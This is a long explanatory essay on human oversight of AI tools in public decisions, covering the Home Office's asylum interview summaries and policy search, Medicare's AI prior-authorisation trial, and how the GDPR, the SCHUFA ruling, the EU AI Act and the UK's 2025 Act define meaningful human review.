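A claimant explains why he fears persecution in an interview whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then decides whether he fears persecution for a reason such as his religion or political opinion, and whether he would be reasonably likely to suffer it if he went home. For the second question, she consults the Home Office's notes on his country. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, stresses that she must take everything material into account.

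Suppose a man talks mainly about avoiding military service but mentions on page 34 that police arrested his brother after a prayer meeting. A summary that covers the military service and omits the arrest contains no false statement. The caseworker asks the policy tool what happens to men who avoid conscription, and it answers accurately that they usually face a fine. Because nothing in the summary suggested that religion was relevant, she refuses the claim without asking about it.

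She could have checked the transcript for an arrest the software had invented, but to discover an omission she has to read the transcript without knowing what she is looking for. The legal opinion cites research in which language models relied too heavily on the beginning and end of long texts and handled implied meaning poorly. That research did not test the Home Office's tools, but both weaknesses would matter in an asylum interview.

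### A pilot without the faulty summaries

The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 and published its results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
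| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

An hour per case is a substantial saving when tens of thousands of people are waiting for a decision. But the estimates are rough, because the Home Office picked offices that were available and relied on staff to log their own work.

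The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its standard with and without each tool. It concluded that the tools had neither helped nor harmed the quality of decisions. It did not publish the size of the sample.

This result provides very little evidence about human oversight of the summaries. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled the claims whose summaries had been removed in the usual way. They only used summaries that a specialist had approved, so the pilot didn't test whether they could catch a faulty one. The Home Office could have tested this by leaving some faulty summaries in and having a specialist check those decisions before they went out.

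Even after the specialists' check, six of the 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the 11 caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought a summary had influenced a decision. Their answers deserve some weight, since the volunteers in Green and Chen's bail experiment judged fairly well how much a score had swayed them. But if a summary left out a fact and the caseworker never saw it, she could not report how the omission affected her decision.

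The measure of quality was also weak. It came from Calibre, where Home Office specialists record their assessments of decisions. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that senior caseworkers who checked these assessments found only 38% satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The share was even lower the year before, when the summary pilot took place. Unreliable assessments could easily have hidden a difference between the two groups.

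Tuckett's findings also show that caseworkers would not read every file carefully without these tools. His inspectors calculated that only 54% of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. A good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker notice something she would otherwise have missed. The pilot found no such benefit, but its measure might not have detected one.

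### What the checks have found since the rollout

The Home Office gave the policy tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. The summary tool went into use on 27 April 2026, according to the minister Alex Norris's parliamentary answer *Asylum* (2026). Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Press reports say it was GPT-4, and the Home Office has publicly called it only "a Large Language Model". It is therefore uncertain which model caseworkers used in the pilot, though either was old by the time of the full rollout.

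Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries since then. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 are unexplained. Specialists also did a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30. If those 30 are the confirmed failures among the 203, the failure rate is about 15%.

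Open Rights Group says the error rate is higher than in the pilot, but the two figures measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. Under the current rules, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A summary that omitted the brother's arrest might therefore pass.

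Open Rights Group says specialists checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. Illingworth gets the same figure by assuming about 70,000 summaries in four months, based on the number of cases the Home Office handles. That number looks too high, because Tuckett reports that the whole queue for a first decision was about 58,500 in October 2025. If there were 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked 1%. Either way, a random sample of 203 would be large enough to show that serious faults are common, but too small to compare nationalities or kinds of claim.

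Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even a tenth of the summaries were faulty, caseworkers must have left nearly all the faults unreported. They may still have noticed them, since a caseworker who sees a mistake might ignore the summary and go back to the transcript without reporting it, as the Polish clerks often worked around a bad result without recording an override.

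The claimant could spot an omission more easily than anyone, but the Home Office does not tell him that it has used the tool or show him the summary. He or his lawyer can get the transcript and, if he loses, a written decision. He might notice that the decision ignores his brother's arrest, and he could then appeal to a judge, but he would join a queue of 104,400 asylum appeals. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, some of those judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in a decision template. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain responsible for the judgment. They can also ask it to compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and point out omissions. This use is promising, but it would not catch a fact that is also missing from the summaries.

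Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office told WIRED that caseworkers use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy, and that it will publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing his topics for next year, but has not announced an inspection.

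### Saving time while reading everything

Caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they decide. Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the time saving, because the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

The pilot data are consistent with caseworkers reading every page more quickly or reading half the pages carefully. The 32% time saving implies that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to about 49, which still allows roughly a minute per page for a 50-page transcript. People also read faster when they know what a document is about, and users described the summary as a refresher.

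Pressure on caseworkers makes them more likely over time to rely on the summary instead of reading the transcript. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, and 84% of the caseworkers whom inspectors surveyed believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. If managers come to expect the 23-minute saving, a caseworker who reads everything at her old pace will fall behind. The main routine check is whether she considered all the documents, but her file may look the same whether she read the transcript or relied on the summary.

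The summary is slow to check because its designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages for its source. Some users said this took up most of the time the summary saved. The policy tool does give references, and users found its information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries.

Adding references to the summaries would be a clear improvement. In the maze experiments described earlier, people caught more wrong advice when checking it was easy. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that some people treat the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. References can also lead the caseworker only to facts in the summary, so they would not help her find the arrest on page 34.

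### Medicare's clinicians and the companies that screen requests

An American programme uses human review more selectively. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, and its traditional version rarely made doctors get approval before treating someone. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring approval in six states for certain services, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. CMS had reason to look at skin substitutes, since average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

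In Medicare's test of AI prior authorization, six private companies use software to screen requests. A licensed clinician must sign off before any formal refusal, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The rule requires human review of the answer that could harm the patient. By contrast, officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool can accept a recommendation to deport someone without explaining why.

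The companies' pay works against this safeguard, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves. If a doctor treats a patient without seeking approval, a company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Under CMS's *WISeR payment methodology*, the company may earn a payment for each of these claims it denies, based on the spending avoided. If the rate were 10%, denying a $5,000 claim would earn the company $500 before any adjustment for quality, while approving it would earn nothing.

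CMS does not believe that this encourages denials. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS will monitor denials and can reduce a company's payments or remove it from the programme. CMS also penalises companies for inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). Appeal rates will reveal unjustified denials only if patients and doctors have the energy to contest them.

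Patients received less of the listed care in the first six months. Steroid-injection visits fell by 15.0% and visits for the other listed services by 19.5%. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need approval, so the programme probably caused the fall.

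Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, says they cannot yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. The fall in care includes treatments that companies refused, treatments they delayed and others that doctors never requested because the process was too much trouble. A clinician who signs off refusals can prevent only the refusals. In Texas, officials and the company estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, but some of the rest may have failed only because paperwork was missing. None of these figures measures how often a clinician stopped a refusal that the software suggested.

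Delays have been a problem from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records showing that in the first three months CMS sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or for plans to correct their failings.

Still, an American patient has an advantage over the asylum seeker. Her doctor knows about the refusal, has his own notes and can argue with the company, even if that takes an hour on the phone.

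### Whether a better model would be enough

GPT-4o is much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a newer model would probably write more accurate summaries. The usual objection, based on Bainbridge's point about monitoring, is that people are less likely to notice a fault when faults are rarer. Both can be true, and a short calculation shows how they combine.

Let *e* be the share of summaries with a serious fault and *d* the share of those faults that caseworkers catch. A fault then survives in this share of cases:

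*e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose that *e* is 20% and caseworkers catch half the faults, so a fault survives in 10% of cases. A better model reduces *e* to 2%, but caseworkers become less alert and catch only a tenth of the faults, so a fault now survives in 1.8% of cases. Even if caseworkers caught nothing, a fault would survive in only 2% of cases, still fewer than the original 10%. More generally, a better model is certain to reduce surviving faults if its error rate is lower than the share of cases in which faults survive now.

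The objection is therefore a poor reason to keep using a worse model, but it shows how little the human in the loop would contribute with a better one. In the example, caseworkers stop a fault in one case in ten with the worse model and in one case in 500 with the better one. The Home Office could still truthfully say that a trained person makes every decision, although claimants would be relying almost entirely on the model's accuracy.

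Nobody has measured *d* for these summaries, but caseworkers would have few chances to learn from rare faults. According to Tuckett, they typically leave after about 11 months. A caseworker who decides two claims a week would handle about 95 in that time. If 20% of the summaries were faulty, she would receive about 19 bad ones, enough to learn what to look for. At 1%, she would probably receive one. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors when it later gave them wrong guidance. His opinion article doesn't give the size of this effect, so it supports the direction of the effect in the example but not the numbers.

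The error rate could also be high for a particular group even if the average is low. The legal opinion cites research suggesting that language models are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe. The summary pilot had enough cases to compare outcomes for only the most common nationality. And the calculation assumes that caseworkers keep reading the transcripts. If the Home Office responds to a better model by allowing less time for each claim, caseworkers may miss things unrelated to the summary.

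AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction, would make review harder still. An agent could summarise the interview, decide which policy questions to ask and draft the refusal. In the example of the two brothers, the omission would affect all three steps, yet the caseworker would still receive a coherent letter that quotes the policy accurately. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after an agent repeatedly asks for permission. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

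Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no new experiment, and much of their evidence about agents comes from programming. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, but asylum caseworkers have no such test for their decisions. Tuckett found that they don't even get regular feedback from the tribunals that hear appeals against those decisions.

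## What European and British law asks of the human reviewer

Under European and British data-protection law, asylum decisions can count as automated even if a trained person decides every claim, unless that person's involvement is meaningful. The EU's AI Act will go further by regulating how developers design certain systems and whom an authority may put in charge of overseeing them, but those rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

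### Three kinds of oversight policy

Green based his criticism of human oversight on a survey of 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals. He sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation |
| Insist on human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
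| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions involving facial recognition |

All 20 documents in the first group were laws or bills, while five of the seven that required meaningful input were only guidance. The counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the documents through searches, news stories and earlier research. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion, including the *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS, concern American risk tools that he picked out as controversial.

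None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three ideas in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, she must understand how it works, and she must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's output. A public authority can point to a written rule to prove that she was allowed to disagree, but proving that she weighed the information is much harder.

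### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a benefit normally would. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments, because a parliament can authorise its own agencies to automate.

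The word "solely" may also give agencies an easy way around the article. Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 1,000 claims a day. If the refusals take effect automatically, Article 22 applies. But the agency could hire a clerk to click "confirm" on each one, which would take about five and a half hours a day at 20 seconds a claim. It could then argue that a human had made every decision. The claimants would be no better off, and if the argument succeeded, they would lose the article's protection. Green warns that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions may encourage this kind of arrangement.

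European regulators warn in their guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the oversight must be more than token. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, took the same view of rubber-stamping in guidance that Green cites.

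The clerk with 20 seconds per claim clearly fails this standard. An official who spends ten minutes on each file and still nearly always agrees with the software is harder to judge. The guidelines do not set a minimum review time or a rate of disagreement to distinguish deference from justified agreement. A fixed rate would be a mistake, because officials required to reject 5% of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting good ones.

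Article 22 also leaves out most of the systems that have caused public concern because, as Green points out, public bodies usually already have a person making the final decision in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice and child welfare. People who receive an automated decision may have a right to ask for human intervention, but they must first know about the decision and have the means to challenge it. Meanwhile the harm may continue, as it did for the British families who went without Child Benefit while they gathered documents.

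Enforcement has so far done little to clarify the harder cases, in which a human does some review. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that in 2026 a European data-protection authority fined a company whose software had deactivated accounts that people used to earn money. The software did this in response to suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and 171 people complained. This appears to be the €825 million fine on Uber discussed in Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). The authority found that no human had assessed the cases, so it did not have to decide how much assessment would have been enough. The company could still appeal.

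French administrative law gives people some rights whether or not a human was involved in a decision, so an agency cannot escape the matching duties by adding a reviewer. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, explain that an authority must tell people how and to what degree an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where the data came from, even if the algorithm only assisted an official.

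### When the score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender rejected a woman's loan application after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the company to explain the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

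The EU court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. The EU court was concerned that people could otherwise get an explanation from neither organisation. The lender could not explain the score because it had never seen how it was calculated, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the ground that someone else had made the decision.

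For government systems, the ruling means that Article 22 can still cover the earlier steps of a process that ends with a person. It also places responsibility on the organisation that calculates the score, where Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to move. But the court did not say how heavily the decision-maker must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. The case also involved a score that one organisation sold to another, so courts may have to work out how the ruling applies when a single authority produces the score and acts on it.

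Reliance is also hard to measure. An official who refuses 95% of people with low scores might have refused most of them without the score, so her refusal rate alone doesn't show that she draws strongly on it. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the algorithm even without seeing its recommendation. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would have greatly overestimated the algorithm's influence.

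The ruling may also not cover scores that only select people for investigation. In the Dutch childcare-benefit cases, the tax authority could have argued that the official refused the benefit based on a family's paperwork rather than the score, even though the score had led her to check that paperwork. The family's lawyer would have had to show that selection was itself a significant decision, or that the refusal still depended heavily on the score.

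### The Polish clerk as an illustration

Applying Article 22 of the GDPR to the clerks can only be an illustration. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling of the unemployed on other grounds, and the GDPR applied only during about the last year of the system.

The profile had significant effects because profile III excluded people from nearly all the regular programmes. It is less certain that the decision was "solely" automated. The clerk chose the answers and had the authority to change the result, but she rarely did so and rarely had time to consider everything relevant.

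The ministry would have struggled to argue that clerks were meaningfully involved because they selected the answers. If entering data were enough, hardly any system with a form would fall under Article 22. Some clerks did exercise judgement through the answers, but to use this as a defence, the ministry would have had to point to staff who entered answers they knew were inaccurate.

*SCHUFA* would probably have weakened the ministry's case further. The ministry's formula produced the profile, and a clerk in a separate local office relied on it in nearly every case. If a court treated the profile as the decision, the ministry could reply that a statute had authorised profiling, but that statute would have needed suitable safeguards. Jobseekers could neither appeal against the profile nor see which answers the clerk had selected. On these facts the system would probably have failed, mainly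 because it lacked safeguards. A right to see and correct the answers would have helped jobseekers more than a second look by the same hurried clerk.

### What the AI Act requires of developers and authorities

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in benefits, employment, policing, migration and the courts. A system stays in this category even if a human makes the final decision. Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, the organisation that develops the system, and Article 26 with the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

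Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
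- stop the system safely

The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. A separate article allows anyone significantly affected by such a decision to ask for an explanation of the system's role. These duties still apply when a human reviewer is involved, unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR. Kastanas and Pavlidis add that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

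Mentioning automation bias will not help officials who, like the Polish clerks, already doubt the software but lack time or fear their supervisors. The word "support" in Article 26 might cover these problems, since an official with only four minutes per case or with a manager who punishes disagreement is not getting the support she needs. But the Act sets no minimum time and does not forbid employers from requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with the software.

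The deployer must also make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. This limit is fair to an agency that relies on another organisation's register, but it does not help a person whose entry in that register is wrong.

#### The two-person check

Article 14 has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The authority may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

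The word "separately" matters because a second check may add little if the first influences it. Suppose each of two officers misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second officer knows that the first has confirmed the match and tends to agree with him, the pair may miss nearly one in five. Their mistakes may also coincide because both trust the machine. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

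The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

#### Systems that may escape the Act

Some of the simplest systems may fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The Polish tool would probably have been excluded, since people had set all its points and cut-offs. The GDPR would still have applied, because Article 22 has no such limit.

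VioGén's fixed formula might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI, although the Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as AI, Spain will have to reconcile its ban on lowering a score with the requirement that officers can override the output. It could point out that Article 14 requires each oversight power only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and that letting officers only raise scores protects women. This seems a reasonable defence, but no court has tested it.

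A system on the high-risk list can also be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, but a European version of the Home Office's summary tool might if regulators treat summarising evidence as merely preparatory. That classification would matter because an omission from a summary can change a decision as much as a bad score can.

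The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the listed uses, including most government uses, they now apply from 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, an EU citizen who objects to a token reviewer must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

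### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's provisions on automated decisions, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, put into statute a standard that had appeared mostly in guidance when Green did his survey. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

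That requirement resembles the question in *SCHUFA* about how strongly a lender relied on a score. The EU court decided *SCHUFA* after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

The 2025 Act contains different tests for different parts of the state.

| Who takes the decision | When the rules on automated decisions apply |
|---|---|
| Most organisations, including benefits and immigration authorities | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement |
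| Police and other law-enforcement bodies | The same, but only if the effect on the person is adverse |
| Intelligence services | No human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because a human needs only the opportunity to intervene, even if nobody uses it. The Dutch grant officials who merely pressed a button in the early 1980s would have passed. The police can omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

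The Act also relaxed the rules on full automation. Most organisations may now fully automate significant decisions that use ordinary personal data, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Because agencies can often automate openly, they have less reason than before to add a nominal human reviewer.

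The agency still has some reason to do so, because a human reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful releases it from those safeguards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, distinguishes two roles for human review. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, while review afterwards is a remedy. A claimant may lose that remedy because an official has supposedly already examined the case. LOTI notes that other duties of review and transparency often apply in the public sector, so the claimant may still have another remedy.

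The new test could matter in cases like HMRC's 2025 Child Benefit suspensions, which staff made before it took effect. In a similar case today, a family could argue that a temporary worker with only a travel record was not meaningfully involved in the decision, even if she made the suspension by hand. That argument would be good if she could not see the employment records that might have contradicted the travel data.

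The asylum caseworker is more clearly involved. She reads the evidence and makes the decision, and a summary of an interview is probably not profiling. A court would very likely find her involvement meaningful even if the summary left out the arrest of the claimant's brother. A challenge to that omission would have to rely on other legal duties, including the duty to consider everything material.

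Ministers may declare, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, that a particular kind of review does or does not count as meaningful. They could use this power to approve a 20-second confirmation or to rule one out.

### Guidance that is still a draft

Most public bodies will look to the ICO to define "meaningful". The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

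Organisations seem to have found meaningful human involvement difficult to put into practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, mentions evidence that they implement it inconsistently.

The ICO's most useful advice for government comes from its work on recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* explains that people who help to design or configure a scoring model are not, for that reason alone, meaningfully involved in its decisions. A ministry therefore could not defend an automated refusal by pointing to the experts who chose the cut-off. The ICO also expects employers to review every candidate, not just those with high scores, because no human is involved when the software rejects someone unseen. In a benefits office, the same principle would require someone to review even the refusals that the system classifies as obvious.

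Another part of the draft could exclude many government systems. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the draft excludes systems that merely apply rules set by a human, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. People are unlikely to need a right to contest that kind of decision. But the Dutch student-grant computer also applied rules that people had set, and so did Michigan's fraud software when it averaged wages. If the ICO keeps this exclusion, it should state that the exclusion does not cover rules that decide whether someone receives a benefit or owes a debt.

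Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq does not expect the code to apply before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account, so its examples of adequate and inadequate review could matter more than the wording of the Act.

### The parliamentary committee's standard

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It called for an AI law and a new regulator, and criticised existing law for placing too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that build it.

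Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises its reasoning: the reviewer should have enough information and independence to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This matters because the Polish clerks often had an independent view but kept it to themselves.

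The committee's standard is better than merely requiring a reviewer, but two findings from working systems complicate it. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were less accurate than the algorithm, even though they were independent and well informed. In Colorado, the score may have helped because it shaped how the child-protection teams thought about a family's history. An authority that tried to keep the score from influencing its officials' thinking might lose that benefit. The word "simply" in Crick's summary allows an official to learn from the output as long as she does not just adopt it.

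According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee wants stronger safeguards for automated decisions and a duty to tell people when a system that could significantly affect them uses AI. The duty would help the asylum seeker, who currently does not learn that software summarised his interview. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the ICO had told the committee that the problems AI raises for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". That may be true of privacy in general, but it is hard to judge whether it is true of human review while the guidance remains a draft.

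The government's reply was due by 14 November, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that by late November the deadline had passed "with no commitments". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor also question whether one regulator could know enough about every sector.

### What an authority would have to prove

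The laws cover different parts of what an official needs in order to be in control of a decision.

| Question | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was settled before she saw the case? | Partly, when the score itself counts as the decision | Yes, through design duties and the rights assessment | Partly, through the role of profiling |
| What did the screen show her? | Guidelines expect her to consider all relevant data | She must be able to interpret the output and know its limits | Left to guidance |
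| What did disagreeing cost her? | She needs authority; no rule on time or blame | She needs authority and support | Left to guidance |
| How often did she disagree? | Useful evidence, but no required rate | Logs may help to show it | Useful evidence, but no required rate |
| Did her disagreeing help? | No requirement to find out | No explicit requirement to find out | No requirement to find out |

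Under the GDPR and its British version, an organisation must be able to show that it complies. To show that its reviewers had more than a token role, an authority would need records of what they saw, how long they spent on each case and what happened when they disagreed with the algorithm. To answer a claim based on *SCHUFA*, it could hide the score from reviewers in a random sample of cases and check how often the decisions changed. A British authority would want the same evidence to show how far its decisions depended on profiling. If it admits that a decision was automated, it needs proof that people received notice and that someone dealt with their objections.

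To show that it complies with the AI Act, the provider would need documents explaining how the design lets people interpret and reject the output. The authority would need training records, a list of who can override the system, the system's logs and its own assessment of effects on rights. It could produce all of these even if its officials never disagreed with the system. A test of whether officials notice wrong outputs would be better evidence, since Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Regulators have yet to establish whether they will require such a test.

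No law in the table expressly requires an authority to check whether its officials' overrides made decisions better or worse. This omission is defensible if the main purpose of human review is to give people someone who can listen to them and take responsibility. But governments also present review as protection against the algorithm's mistakes, and an official can meet most of these legal standards while introducing new mistakes.

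## Moving oversight from the official to the agency

The test in European and British law is whether an official had real power over a decision, not whether she used it well. Green thinks such rules do harm. If officials cannot reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to review it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame them. He would instead make the agency prove, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned review works.

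### How a promise of review can protect a faulty system

People who want officials to override an algorithm usually distrust its predictions or think it leaves out something important, such as what jail would do to a defendant's children. Green argues that in both cases the agency should improve the algorithm or, if that isn't possible, stop using it. Promising that an official will review the output lets the agency put off that choice.

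Green finds this in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court relied on the trial judge's discretion and his statement that the score had not changed the sentence. Green calls the reasoning circular. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use scores that may not change sentences. The court has a partial answer, because a score could change the outcome of a close case without being the only reason for the sentence. But a bad score would then do damage in close cases, and the judge still cannot check it.

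The promise of human review also lets an agency defend its system in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result just a "second opinion" for staff to review.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. They point out that a proposed EU AI liability directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have benefited from claiming a human role without explaining what the person did.

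Nobody has measured how often a promise of review persuades a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt went ahead with little or no human checking, so governments sometimes adopt bad systems without that promise. Green's claim is more convincing for controversial tools such as American risk scores, whose developers and managers answer criticism by pointing to the official's discretion.

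Green adds that even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose. If officers caught every false match from a facial recognition system, critics of police surveillance would lose their easiest argument, but the surveillance would continue. This objection is to the system's purpose, so it will not persuade people who accept that purpose.

### The official as a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from Elish's term for people blamed for systems they barely control. It points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the person blamed.

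One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

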